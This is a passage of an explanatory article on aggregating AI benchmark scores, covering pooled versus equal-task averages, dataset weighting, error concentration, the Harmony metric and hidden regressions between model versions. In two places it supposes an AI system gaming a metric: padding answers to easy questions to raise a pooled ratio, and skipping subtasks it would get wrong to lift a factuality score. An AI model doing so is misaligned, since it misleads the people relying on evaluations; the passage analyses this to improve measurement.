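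The choice between pooling claims and averaging task scores matters less in DREAM because it caps each report at 30 claims. On the DeepResearch Bench tasks, Smolagents wrote reports of 1,022 to 8,511 words, with a mean of 3,092 and a standard deviation of 1,728, or 56% of the mean. For Tongyi, the standard deviation was only 17% of the mean. If there were no cap and claim counts varied as much as word counts, a correlation of −0.3 between claim count and score, with a standard deviation of 0.15 in scores, would mean that pooling lowered Smolagents' score by 2.5 points and Tongyi's by 0.8. The difference would come from how much their report lengths vary. Under the cap, a report with at least 30 factual claims is scored on 30 claims minus the unverifiable ones, whatever its length.

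### Winning every task and losing overall

Now add a system B, which writes a long answer to the easy question and a short one to the hard question.

| | Easy task | Hard task | Equal-task average | Pooled ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 9/10 = 0.90 | 45/90 = 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| System B | 72/90 = 0.80 | 4/10 = 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.76 |

A is ten points more accurate on both tasks, yet B's pooled ratio is 22 points higher. This is *Simpson's paradox*, in which a comparison that holds within every group reverses in the pooled data. It happens here because A made 90% of its claims on the hard task and B made 90% of its claims on the easy one.

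Both pooled ratios are correct, and the editor in the earlier example would find more errors in A's output. But A's material was mostly hard and B's was mostly easy, so the ratios are a bad guide to which system to use.

The reversal is possible only because the two systems have different weights. If both have the same weights, the difference between their averages is

$$\frac{\sum_t w_t \,(F_t^A - F_t^B)}{\sum_t w_t}$$

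which is positive whenever A wins every task. In this example it is 0.10 for any weights at all. Benchmarks that score answers against a fixed list, such as GAMUT, set the number of checks themselves, so a system that wins every task also wins the pooled ratio. The risk arises when the claims come from the systems' own answers, as in DeepResearchEval. There a system could raise its pooled ratio by writing more about easy questions, even if the additions were no more accurate than the rest of the answer. Its equal-task average would stay the same.

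Even with fixed weights, if A scores higher on some tasks and B on others, their ranking can depend on whether the tasks where A scores higher have more checks.

In an equal-task average, one wrong claim in a two-claim answer lowers the benchmark score as much as 45 wrong claims in a 90-claim answer, because either answer's score falls by 0.50. This is awkward, but for comparing systems it is usually easier to accept than task weights that depend on each system's answers.

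### How much the choice changes published results

*Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) tests how well chatbots understand Word, Excel and PowerPoint files, and it reports both averages. Its File Fidelity part has 902 narrow questions about what a file contains, such as a value in a table or the text of a comment. Its Domain Q&A part has 120 questions that call for professional analysis of real documents from 12 industries, including finance, healthcare and energy.

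Each question comes with a list of statements that a good answer should make. The 902 narrow questions have 1,305 statements in total, and the 120 analytical ones have 5,414, or about 45 each. Domain experts wrote and reviewed the statements for the analytical questions. Three language models judge whether an answer makes each statement, and the majority decides. The models don't see the original files, so the grading depends on the experts having written correct statements.

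The researchers typed the questions into the companies' public chat websites in April and May 2026. Their headline score is the pooled ratio, the share of all checks that the answers pass. The table compares this ratio with the equal-task average for Domain Q&A.

| System | Pooled ratio | Equal-task average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 59.35% | 62.70% | 3.35 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56.83% | 59.97% | 3.14 |
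| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.75% | 49.21% | 3.46 |

The equal-task figures are about three points higher, and the order is the same. The covariance formula implies that questions with more checks have lower scores on average, and Shaik and colleagues interpret the gap the same way.

Part of the reason may be that checks on the same question depend on one another. One question required computing operating cash flow per dollar of a certain kind of deferred revenue. A system divided $945 million by $16 billion instead of $1.76 billion, so its result was about nine times too small. An answer with such a mistake also fails every later check that uses the result. A single mistake can therefore lower the pooled ratio as much as a dozen unrelated errors, but it can lower the equal-task average by at most that question's share, 1/120 of the total.

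The two parts of the benchmark have separate scores, and a merged score would depend heavily on how they are weighted. Domain Q&A has 81% of the checks but 12% of the questions. The table below shows the published scores merged in three ways. The last row is approximate because it uses pooled scores for each type of file in File Fidelity.

| Weighting of the merged benchmark | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 Thinking |
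|---|---|---|
| Every check counts equally | 61.8% | 62.2% |
| Each part counts for half | 69.6% | 66.8% |
| Every question counts equally | about 81% | about 73% |

Claude scores much higher than GPT-5.5 on Word files in File Fidelity (91.5% versus 68.7%), while GPT-5.5 scores slightly higher on analysis. Depending on the weights, a single benchmark score could show the two models tied or Claude eight points ahead, so reporting the parts separately makes more sense.

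A second example comes from a benchmark for finding research papers. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *TaxoBench*, gave seven deep research agents the topics of 72 published surveys on language models and counted how many of the papers cited by the human experts each agent found. The main results table has three columns, and they follow different conventions:

- Recall, the share of the experts' papers that the agent found, is pooled over all 72 surveys.
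- Precision, the share of the agent's papers that the experts also cited, is an equal-survey average.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of those two figures.

Zhang and colleagues explain this in an appendix. They tried six definitions of recall to confirm which one the table used, and the pooled definition reproduced the published column.

Counting each survey equally would raise recall by 0.5 to 1.7 points. The best agent, OpenAI's o3, would go from 20.92% to 22.14%, and the ranking of the seven agents would stay the same. Some of the gains are large in relative terms, such as Perplexity's rise from 6.61% to 7.98%, an increase of about a fifth. If F1 also used the equal-survey recall, Perplexity's lead over DeepSeek, 7.01 to 6.97, would become a tie at about 7.7.

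Both benchmarks use fixed lists, so all systems share the same weights and their scores move in the same direction. This makes the stable rankings less surprising. It also makes them weak evidence about benchmarks that pool claims from answers of different lengths, where each system has its own weights.

### Combining several datasets

The same question comes up again when a benchmark draws on several sets of tasks. Ben Avraham and colleagues ran DREAM on the 50 English tasks of DeepResearch Bench, 80 from LiveResearchBench, which concentrates on questions that need recent information, and 101 from ResearchRubrics, a set with grading criteria written by experts. These are the factuality scores:

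| Dataset | Tasks | LangChain | Smolagents | Tongyi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench | 50 | 46.02 | 57.64 | 58.58 |
| LiveResearchBench | 80 | 38.11 | 56.90 | 51.69 |
| ResearchRubrics | 101 | 49.13 | 59.38 | 56.06 |
| Published aggregate | 231 | 44.64 | 58.15 | 55.09 |

The last row is a mean weighted by the number of tasks. For LangChain,

$$\frac{50 \times 46.02 + 80 \times 38.11 + 101 \times 49.13}{231} = 44.64$$

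This is the same as averaging all 231 per-task scores at once, so each task counts equally, whichever dataset it comes from. Counting each dataset equally instead would give 44.42 for LangChain, 57.97 for Smolagents and 55.44 for Tongyi.

Tongyi leads Smolagents by 0.94 points on DeepResearch Bench but trails by 5.21 and 3.32 on the other two datasets. Smolagents leads in the aggregate, and that order is fairly robust to changes in the weights. If the other two datasets keep their relative weights, DeepResearch Bench would need about 82% of the total weight, up from 22%, for Tongyi to draw level.

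DeepResearch Bench's 22% weight depends more on which tasks were convenient to use than on the benchmark's importance. It contributes 50 tasks because the researchers used only its English half, and LiveResearchBench contributes 80 because that is how many are public. With all 100 of its tasks included, DeepResearch Bench would have had a weight of 36%.

Missing scores can silently change the weights. DREAM also reports an aggregate for the reputation of cited websites. Task counts of 50, 80 and 5 reproduce all three systems' figures to two decimal places, but the full counts of 50, 80 and 101 do not. Apparently only five of the 101 ResearchRubrics tasks entered that aggregate. With the full weights, Smolagents would have scored 10.50 instead of 17.96, and LangChain 87.13 instead of 85.08. The factuality column is not affected.

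### Averaging before or after combining

When a score combines two measures, the order of the calculation affects the result. DREAM's citation integrity combines attribution, the share of claims that have a citation, with faithfulness, the degree to which the cited pages support them. The published formula averages each measure over all tasks and then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. An alternative is to take the harmonic mean for each report and then average the results.

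The share of claims that a report cites a source for can differ widely from its faithfulness. For example, one report might cite a source for 90% of its claims but have a faithfulness of 10%, while another has the opposite figures.

| | Attribution | Faithfulness | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Report 2 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 from the averages, 0.18 from the reports |

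Neither report has good citations, but averaging first hides this because each report's high score on one ingredient offsets the other report's low score. The harmonic mean of the averages is never lower than the average of the harmonic means, and the two are equal only if the ratio of the ingredients is the same in every report. Ben Avraham and colleagues chose the harmonic mean to penalize reports that do well on one ingredient and badly on the other, so computing it for each report before averaging would fit that purpose better.

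Some of the published figures may come from the second method. LangChain's attribution is roughly 75 to 80 out of 100 and its faithfulness roughly 10 to 20, according to an appendix. Even the lowest values in those ranges, 75 and 10, have a harmonic mean of 17.6, but LangChain's published citation integrity is lower, at 14.43 on DeepResearch Bench and 11.90 on LiveResearchBench. Averaging report by report would produce lower figures like these. So would a faithfulness score slightly below the stated range, since about 6.4 would give 11.90.

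This ambiguity has long existed in machine learning, where researchers often summarize a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, by its "macro F1". In a 2019 note titled *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, Juri Opitz and Sebastian Burst pointed out that the name is used for two formulas. One averages the F1 scores of the categories, and the other computes F1 from the averaged precision and recall. The results can differ by as much as 0.5 and can rank classifiers differently. The second formula favors classifiers that have high precision and low recall in some categories and the reverse in others.

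A related choice appears in a benchmark of everyday search questions. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DailyReport*, split each question into subtasks. A judge model gives subtask $k$ an instruction-following score $i_k$ of 0, 0.5 or 1, and a factuality score $f_k$ between 0 and 1. For the subtasks that involve facts, the overall factuality score is

$$\frac{\sum_k i_k f_k}{\sum_k i_k}$$

The reasoning is that if an agent is asked to list the Chinese universities in a ranking and doesn't, there is nothing to check. But the formula makes the weights depend on the system. Suppose an agent scores 0.80 for factuality on one subtask and ignores another. The formula gives it 0.80, whereas averaging the products $i_k f_k$ over both subtasks would give 0.40. An agent that skips the subtasks it would get wrong therefore improves its factuality score, although its separate instruction-following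 score falls. The effect is probably small for the 17 systems Han and colleagues tested, because their average instruction-following scores ranged from 0.917 to 0.989.

### Weights from user demand

Neither counting tasks nor counting claims takes account of what people ask. If $q_j$ is the share of user requests on topic $j$ and $\bar F_j$ is a system's average score on that topic, the demand-weighted score is

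$$F_{\text{demand}} = \sum_j q_j \bar F_j$$

Benchmark designers can apply these weights after testing or choose tasks in the same proportions beforehand. If they choose tasks this way, the equal-task average is already demand-weighted.

DeepResearch Bench takes the second approach. Du and colleagues started with 96,147 anonymized queries to a chatbot with web search. A language model picked out the 44,019 that called for several rounds of searching and a proper report, then sorted them into 22 topics. The researchers allotted 100 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, to the topics in proportion to the number of queries in each.

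Demand determined how many tasks each topic received, but specialists with a doctorate or at least five years of experience wrote the tasks and aimed to make them hard enough to test the agents' limits. An average over these tasks therefore measures performance on difficult questions about popular topics, and a typical user's question is presumably easier. The proportions are also coarse because there are only 100 tasks, so a topic with 0.4% of the queries must get either no task or at least 2.5 times its share.

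This balance is easy to lose when datasets are combined. In DREAM's aggregate, 181 tasks from other datasets outnumber the DeepResearch Bench tasks. Those datasets have their own mix of topics, so the combined average no longer follows the query counts.

DailyReport's tasks are closer to users' actual questions. Its task writers began with trending topics and users' comments on platforms such as Facebook, Reddit, Weibo and Zhihu, and turned them into 150 realistic requests. But what people discuss in public may differ from what they ask a search agent in private, especially about health or money. The designers also set the split between 100 tasks that mainly require finding facts and 50 that mainly require analysis.

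Shaik and colleagues chose to cover their 12 industries roughly equally rather than weight them by demand, and they mention weighting by each industry's contribution to the economy as a possible next step. One set of weights can't suit everybody. In their results, for example, Claude beats Gemini by 11 points on Domain Q&A overall, but Gemini leads on finance questions by 50.3% to 46.4%. A bank choosing between the two would do better to look at the finance score, though with some caution, since no industry has more than 15 questions.

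## What the average hides: spread and concentrated failure

A bank can consult the finance score only if the benchmark publishes it. If the benchmark publishes only the average, that number still loosely limits what the individual task scores could be.

### What a mean implies

Suppose the per-task scores lie between 0 and 1 and have the mean $m$. Squaring a number between 0 and 1 never makes it larger, so the mean of the squared scores is at most $m$. The variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, which gives

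$$\mathrm{Var}(F) \le m - m^2 = m(1-m)$$

The variance reaches this limit only if every score is 0 or 1. For a mean of 0.80, the limit is 0.16, or a standard deviation of 0.40.

The mean also limits how many tasks can have low scores. Call the distance from a perfect score, $1 - F_t$, the task's *shortfall*. The average shortfall is $1 - m$. If a share $q$ of the tasks score $c$ or lower, each of them has a shortfall of at least $1 - c$, so together they contribute at least $q(1-c)$ to the average shortfall. That can't be more than the whole, and so

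$$q \le \frac{1-m}{1-c}$$

For example, with a mean of 0.90, up to one in five tasks (0.10/0.50) can score 0.50 if all the others are perfect.

| Mean | Largest possible standard deviation | Most tasks that can score 0.50 or lower | Most tasks that can score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.49 | 80% | 40% |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 40% | 20% |
| 0.90 | 0.30 | 20% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 0.22 | 10% | 5% |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 2% | 1% |

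System B from the first section, with perfect scores on eight tasks and zeros on two, has both the highest variance and the largest share of zeros possible with a mean of 0.80. Its variance is (8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8²)/10 = 0.16, and a fifth of its tasks score 0. System A scores 0.80 on every task, so its variance is 0.

If the average is 0.99, few tasks can have scored very low, but factuality scores for research reports are far lower than that. Tongyi's average of 58.58 on the 50 DeepResearch Bench tasks would be possible even if 20 of its reports had scored zero, though that is very unlikely.

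Publishing the standard deviation $\sigma$ alongside the mean puts a tighter limit on how many tasks can score far below the mean. By Cantelli's inequality, the share of tasks that score at least $d$ below the mean is at most $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2 + d^2)$. If the mean is 0.90 and the standard deviation is 0.10, at most 0.01/(0.01 + 0.16) of the tasks, about 6%, can score 0.50 or lower, compared with 20% when only the mean is known.

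### Measuring how concentrated the errors are

The standard deviation measures how much scores differ, but not what share of the errors comes from the worst tasks. Systems A and B and a third system, C, each make 60 false claims across ten reports of 30 claims, so all three average 0.80. A makes six false claims in every report, B makes 30 in each of two reports and none in the rest, and C's reports have 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 6, 9, 12 and 20.

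The simplest measure of *failure concentration* is the share of all errors that fall in the worst tenth of the tasks. Here the worst tenth is a single report, which contains 10% of A's errors, 50% of B's and 33% (20 of 60) of C's.

The *Lorenz curve*, which economists use to describe income inequality, shows the distribution of errors more fully. It plots $L(p)$, the share of all errors found in the fraction $p$ of tasks with the fewest errors. The best five of C's reports have 9 of the 60 errors, so $L(0.5) = 0.15$. The best eight have 28, so $L(0.8) = 0.47$. If every task had the same number of errors, the curve would be a diagonal line.

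The *Gini coefficient* is twice the area between that diagonal and the curve. With $T$ tasks and error counts $e_1 \le e_2 \le \dots \le e_T$, it is

$$G = \frac{2\sum_i i\,e_i}{T\sum_i e_i} - \frac{T+1}{T}$$

For C, the sum of $i\,e_i$ is 478, so the coefficient is 956/600 − 1.1 = 0.49.

| System | Average | Standard deviation | Errors in the worst tenth | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
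| A | 0.80 | 0 | 10% | 0 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 50% | 0.80 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.19 | 33% | 0.49 |

Gini coefficients are hard to compare between systems with different averages, because a report can't contain more errors than claims, which limits how concentrated errors can be. When all tasks have the same number of claims, the coefficient can't exceed the mean score. B's 0.80 is therefore the maximum for its average, while a system that averages 0.99 could reach 0.99. Chance also produces some concentration. If every claim had the same 20% probability of being false, reports of 30 claims would still differ in their error counts, and the coefficient would be around 0.2 rather than 0.

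In real per-task scores, spread and concentration can move in opposite directions. Ben Avraham and colleagues publish a score for every question in an experiment on outdated information. The scores measure key-information coverage (the share of essential facts that a report includes), not factuality, so a shortfall means missing information rather than false claims. The researchers chose 20 questions with fast-changing answers and had Smolagents write several reports on each. One report could draw on everything available in December 2025. For another, the search tool hid anything published after January 1, 2025. The last three rows of the table are calculated from the published scores.

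| | Current information | Information up to January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average coverage | 79.35 | 44.80 |
| Lowest and highest | 46.88 and 100 | 0 and 88.35 |
| Standard deviation | 12.9 | 25.0 |
| Share of the total shortfall in the worst two questions | 22% | 18% |
| Gini coefficient of the shortfalls | 0.35 | 0.26 |

Only seven of the 20 outdated reports scored within ten points of their average of 44.80. The report on papal leadership scored 0, since a new pope took office in 2025, and the one on Disney's search for a new chief executive scored 88.

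With current information, the scores are much closer together, but the remaining shortfall is somewhat more concentrated because it is smaller overall and several reports have almost none. Errors can therefore be unevenly distributed even when the standard deviation is low.

### Few tasks or one subject

None of these measures depends on what the tasks are about. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, 20 in each of five subjects, and three systems each average 0.90.

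| Pattern | Task scores | Subject averages | Standard deviation | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors spread thinly | 0.90 on every task | 0.90 in every subject | 0 | 0 |
| Errors in a few tasks | 0.50 on four tasks per subject, 1.00 on the rest | 0.90 in every subject | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Errors in one subject | 0.50 on all law tasks, 1.00 on the rest | 0.50 in law, 1.00 elsewhere | 0.20 | 0.80 |

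The last two systems have exactly the same list of scores, so any statistic computed from the list alone is the same for both. Only the subject labels distinguish them. With the labels, one can split the variance into a part within subjects and a part between them. If $q_j$ is the share of tasks in subject $j$, and $\bar F_j$ is the average score there,

$$\mathrm{Var}(F) = \sum_j q_j \mathrm{Var}_j(F) + \sum_j q_j(\bar F_j - \bar F)^2$$

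Both systems have a variance of 0.04. All of that variance is within subjects for the system whose errors are in a few tasks of every subject, and between subjects for the system whose errors are all in law.

The difference matters to users because they know what subject they are asking about. A lawyer who sees the score of 0.50 can use another system, and a chemist can ignore it. When errors occur in a fifth of the answers in every subject, users can't avoid them unless they can tell from the question which answers will be wrong. When errors are spread thinly across all reports, every report needs some checking, but none is worthless. Which pattern is worst depends on the use. A newspaper that checks every claim before printing might not mind two disastrous drafts in ten, since it can throw them away. Someone who reads one answer about a drug interaction would probably prefer a system that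 is never disastrous.

### Differences between subjects and components

Scores on real benchmarks do differ between subjects, but each subject usually has too few tasks to measure the differences well. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, tested three of OpenAI's GPT models 50 times on each of 500 graduate-level exam questions from SuperGPQA. GPT-5.6 Sol, the newest model, was right 67.1% of the time. In the three subjects with more than 50 questions, it scored 62.9% in science, 70.3% in engineering and 74.4% in medicine. Among subjects with at least ten questions, its scores ranged from 27.4% in agronomy to 82.9% in history, but agronomy has only ten questions and history has 16.

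Scores for research reports also vary by subject. In *DEER*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) had deep research systems write reports on 50 expert-level topics in 13 subjects. The systems generally scored higher in artificial intelligence, engineering and psychology than in history and physics. The scores cover the whole report, including structure and style. With only about four topics per subject, a few awkward topics could account for a low score in history.

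The same benchmark shows differences between components more clearly. Its overall score is the mean of seven ratings out of 10. One of these, information integrity, depends on whether sources support the claims in the report. GPT-5.2 with reasoning but no web search scores 5.89 overall, and Claude Opus 4.5 in its deep research mode scores 5.98, but their information integrity ratings are 2.11 and 5.96. GPT-5.2 makes up the difference with better ratings for structure, style and several other qualities. Its low integrity rating doesn't mean that most of its claims are false, because a model that can't search will also struggle to cite pages that support what it writes. But anyone choosing between the two for factual work would learn almost nothing from the overall scores.

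Two models with the same accuracy can still differ in how often they give a wrong answer rather than decline to answer. *AA-Omniscience* tests factual knowledge and lets models decline. According to *Beyond Confidence* (2026), it has 6,000 questions in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. When the benchmark appeared, *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported 39% accuracy for both Grok 4 and GPT-5. It also reported their hallucination rates, meaning the share of questions not answered correctly on which a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining. The rate was 64% for Grok 4 and 81% for GPT-5. Each model failed to answer 61% of the questions correctly, so Grok 4 gave wrong answers to about 39% of all questions and GPT-5 to about 49%.

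The Office Comprehension Benchmark, which tests models on Word, Excel and PowerPoint files, has some of the sharpest contrasts. GPT-5.5 Thinking answers 68.7% of the checks on Word files correctly, but when Shaik and colleagues break the result down by the part of the file a question concerns, it scores 6% on hyperlinks, 6% on metadata, 17% on fonts and 17% on headers. Claude Opus 4.7 scores 100% on hyperlinks. The tests went through the public chat websites, so the likely explanation is that some of these sites pass on a document's text but lose much of its formatting. Users could easily work around this concentrated failure if they knew about it, but they can't see it from the 68.7% figure.

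Breaking scores down by category can also mislead. On Excel files, all three systems in the benchmark do better on medium-sized workbooks than on small ones. Shaik and colleagues attribute this to the mix of questions. Small workbooks contain more tables that nobody has formally marked as tables in Excel, and every system scores between 48% and 58% on those. The gap is therefore probably due to question type rather than file size. Differences between subjects can arise the same way if, for instance, a benchmark's history questions ask for exact dates and its psychology questions ask for general explanations.

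### Losses behind a higher average

An average can also hide changes on individual tasks when a new version of a model replaces an old one. In the experiment on outdated information, average coverage was 35 points lower in the reports limited to January 2025, but two of the 20 questions had higher scores. A rise in the average can likewise hide losses. If the average goes from $m$ to $m'$, the share of tasks that drop from a perfect score to zero can be as large as the smaller of $m$ and $1 - m'$. A system that improves from 0.80 to 0.85 could drop from a perfect score to zero on 15% of all tasks, provided that it now gets all the others entirely right.

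Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, points out that a two-point gain could mean a slight improvement everywhere, a large improvement on a few questions, or many improvements that slightly outnumber the losses. Cacioli tested two pairs of small open models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions in physics, law, psychology and economics, asking each question ten times. Qwen 3 scored 47.7%, compared with 44.9% for Qwen 2.5. It did clearly better on 306 questions and clearly worse on 254, with no clear change on the rest. In law, the losses outnumbered the gains by about five to four. Llama 3.1 also beat Llama 3 on average, but had about three losses for every two gains in physics.

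The losses are probably real, although Cacioli's test for chance doesn't show that they are. The test swaps the labels "old" and "new" at random and recounts the losses. Qwen's 254 losses are within the range that such swaps produce. But a swap reverses a change without shrinking it, so the test mainly checks whether gains and losses are balanced. The size of the changes is better evidence, because the median shift among Qwen's changed questions was 90 percentage points, or nine answers in ten, which is far too large for random variation between answers. The Llama results are less secure because the paper gives two different totals for the changed questions, 426 and 591.

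Xu and Wu found the same mixture in much stronger models. They added 100 olympiad mathematics problems and 300 prompts with precise instructions to the 500 knowledge questions, and asked each one 50 times. They counted a question as changed only if the difference was statistically significant and the share of correct answers had moved by at least 20 points. When they shuffled the two versions' answers together, they almost never found any changes, so the losses in the table are not just noise.

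| Upgrade | Questions | Change in average, points | Clearly better | Clearly worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | Instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

The size of the average gain poorly predicts how many questions got worse. The upgrade to GPT-5.5 raised the mathematics score by 7.3 points and the instruction score by 1.9, but the shares of questions that got worse were fairly similar, at 6.0% for mathematics and 8.3% for instructions. An overall gain can also hide a decline in one subject. With GPT-5.5, the knowledge score rose, but accuracy on the 57 medical questions fell from 71.3% to 68.1%. That drop is about two questions, so it is weak evidence about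 medicine in general, and Sol scored above the original 71.3%.

The 3.9-point fall in the instruction score is concentrated in the benchmark's strict score. On the loose score, which ignores small differences in formatting, Sol was only 0.04 points below GPT-5.5. The upgrade would cause problems for a program that needs an exact format, but a human reader would hardly notice the difference.

Losses like these are hard to spot in an ordinary benchmark run, where each model answers each question once. Xu and Wu simulated such a run by keeping one randomly chosen answer per question from each model. Across all their comparisons, including the direct one between GPT-5.4 and Sol, 175 answers changed from right to wrong. Only 87 of these changes were among the 202 losses established by the full data, so a list of changed answers from a single run would have missed more than half of the established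 losses, and about half of its entries would not have been established losses.

These rates are probably higher than on a typical benchmark, because Xu and Wu deliberately chose tests with many questions that the models get right some of the time, and passed over several popular ones where the results hardly vary. Neither study checks claims in long reports, but long reports give a model more ways to do better on some tasks and worse on others, so factuality averages probably hide such losses at least sometimes.

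### Harmony, a score for evenness

Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose a single number that shows whether an average is typical of the different parts of a benchmark. They call it Harmony. It runs from 0 to 1, and they calculate it separately for each model:

1. Sort the questions into clusters. The method treats two questions as similar if the model produces similar probabilities when it answers them. A standard algorithm then forms between 2 and 20 clusters, choosing the number that separates them most cleanly.
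2. Compute the model's accuracy $a_i$ in each cluster. If cluster $i$ contains a share $w_i$ of the questions, the overall accuracy is $\mu = \sum_i w_i a_i$.
3. Measure how close each cluster is to the overall accuracy with a *kernel*, a function that is 1 at zero distance and falls towards 0 as the distance grows:

$$K_i = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{a_i - \mu}{b}\right)^2\right)$$

4. Multiply closeness by size, and rescale so that the results add up to 1: $p_i = w_i K_i / \sum_j w_j K_j$.
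5. Compute the *entropy* of these shares, a measure of how evenly they are distributed, and divide it by its maximum for $k$ clusters:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

The bandwidth $b$ determines how quickly closeness falls off. It is about 1.5 times the median distance between the cluster accuracies and their median, and never less than 0.02.

The method also works with existing subject labels, so it can score the three patterns in the 100-task example. If errors are spread thinly, or concentrated in a few tasks in every subject, each subject has an accuracy of 0.90 and Harmony is 1. If all the errors are in law, $b$ is at its minimum of 0.02. Four subjects are 0.10 above the mean and law is 0.40 below it, so law's share is practically zero and each of the others gets a quarter. Harmony is then log 4/log 5, or 0.86. Harmony therefore detects the weak subject but doesn't distinguish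 thinly spread errors from errors concentrated in a few tasks in every subject.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues computed Harmony for 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 open models from five families. Harmony differed considerably between benchmarks, and it tended to vary more from model to model on benchmarks where its average was low. It rose with model size in the Gemma and OLMo families but fell in the Qwen and Llama families. When the researchers tracked two OLMo models through training, Harmony dipped and then climbed steadily while overall accuracy changed only slightly, so the balance between clusters shifted with little effect on the score.

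They then removed near-duplicate questions so that large groups of them would not dominate the average. Accuracy stayed about the same on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions with high Harmony, but shifted substantially on PubMedQA, which asks about biomedical research and has low Harmony. The PubMedQA shifts were often larger than chance would explain.

Part of that contrast comes from the design, because the share of questions removed depends on Harmony. About 7% are removed from a benchmark with a Harmony of 0.9, but 29% from one with 0.4. Removing four times as many questions would tend to move a score more in any case, so Uzunoğlu and colleagues also analyze how sensitive the results are to the pruning rate. The experiment does show that accuracy on PubMedQA depends on how many questions of each kind it contains, but not which mix is right. They present the pruning as a diagnosis rather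 than a method for building benchmarks.

If a model gets 100% in one half of a benchmark and 20% in the other, both halves are 40 points from the mean of 60%, so they receive equal shares and Harmony is a perfect 1. Because $b$ grows with the differences between clusters, four equal clusters with accuracies of 50%, 55%, 65% and 70% have a Harmony of 0.97, and so do four with 20%, 40%, 80% and 100%. If one cluster contains 90% of the questions and another 10%, Harmony is only 0.47 even when the model is equally accurate in both. Uzunoğlu and colleagues say that Harmony isn't meant to measure the size of the differences and that it depends on cluster sizes as well as performance, but a reader could easily take a high value to mean that the clusters have similar scores. The cluster scores themselves, or just the lowest one, would be harder to misread.

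### Whether performance should be uniform

Reporting Harmony next to accuracy suggests that even performance is better, other things being equal. A reasonable argument for this is that people who get good answers about history and chemistry will tend to trust the same system on tax law, and that trust is justified if the system performs evenly. An average is also easier to use when the score in each subject is close to it.

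But a system can score evenly across tasks because it is mediocre at all of them, as in one example from the Office Comprehension Benchmark. Human annotators with general office skills also answered most of the benchmark's questions about file contents, which gives some idea of how hard each part is.

| | Word | PowerPoint | Excel | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.5% | 86.6% | 71.1% | 20.4 |
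| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 68.7% | 85.9% | 72.6% | 17.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.3% | 64.9% | 61.0% | 9.6 |
| Human annotators | 78.6% | 68.3% | 45.9% | 32.7 |

Gemini's scores vary the least across file types, but it ranks last of the three systems on every type. Claude's scores vary the most, yet it ranks first on two types and a close second on the other. Lowering Claude's Word score to match its Excel score would make its results more even without improving the system.

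Unequal scores may also reflect unequal questions. The humans' scores varied more than any system's, and they found Excel by far the hardest, partly because many of its questions require calculation. In Xu and Wu's data, GPT-5.6 Sol got 72% of the easy knowledge questions right and 53% of the hard ones, as expected. If a benchmark's physics questions are harder than its psychology questions, a lower score in physics doesn't indicate a special weakness there. Easier physics questions could make the scores equal without the system being any better at physics. Uzunoğlu and colleagues accept that low Harmony can come from real differences in ability as well as from an unbalanced benchmark, but differences in question difficulty produce it too.

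Comparing each part with a baseline on the same questions is more informative than comparing the parts with one another. Claude scores highest on Word, then PowerPoint, then Excel, as the annotators do, and it beats them on all three. GPT-5.5 scores 27 points above the annotators on Excel but 10 points below them on Word, the files that people found easiest. Shaik and colleagues write that all three systems beat the annotators on every type of file, but in their own figures GPT-5.5 scores below the annotators on Word, and Gemini scores below them on both Word and PowerPoint. The annotators skipped some questions and were not specialists, so small differences mean little. GPT-5.5's ten-point deficit on Word is harder to dismiss, and it fits with the failures on hyperlinks, fonts and headers.

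## How uncertain the average is

Claude's lead over GPT-5.5 on PowerPoint files was less than one point, and a different set of tasks could easily have reversed the order. Every benchmark score depends partly on which tasks the benchmark includes, and the *standard error* estimates how much the score would vary with a different set.

### Spread and standard error

The usual calculation treats the tasks as a random sample from a much larger collection of similar tasks. If the scores of $T$ tasks have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the standard error of their average is

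$$SE = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{T}}$$

If the scores on 100 tasks have a standard deviation of 0.20, the standard error of their average is 0.02. An average of 0.80 then has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.76 to 0.84 (1.96 standard errors either way).

The 95% confidence interval measures uncertainty in the average, not the spread of individual report scores. If 20 reports score 0.40 and 80 score 0.90, the mean is 0.80, the standard deviation is 0.20, and the interval is about 0.76 to 0.84, though no report scores in that range. With 10,000 reports in the same proportions, the interval would narrow to about 0.796 to 0.804, but the scores would be just as spread out.

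A common shortcut for the standard error on right-or-wrong questions is $\sqrt{m(1-m)/T}$, where $m$ is the mean. It would give 0.04 here. Miller (2024) notes in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that the developers of Llama 3 also used it for fractional scores, which tends to make the error bars too wide.

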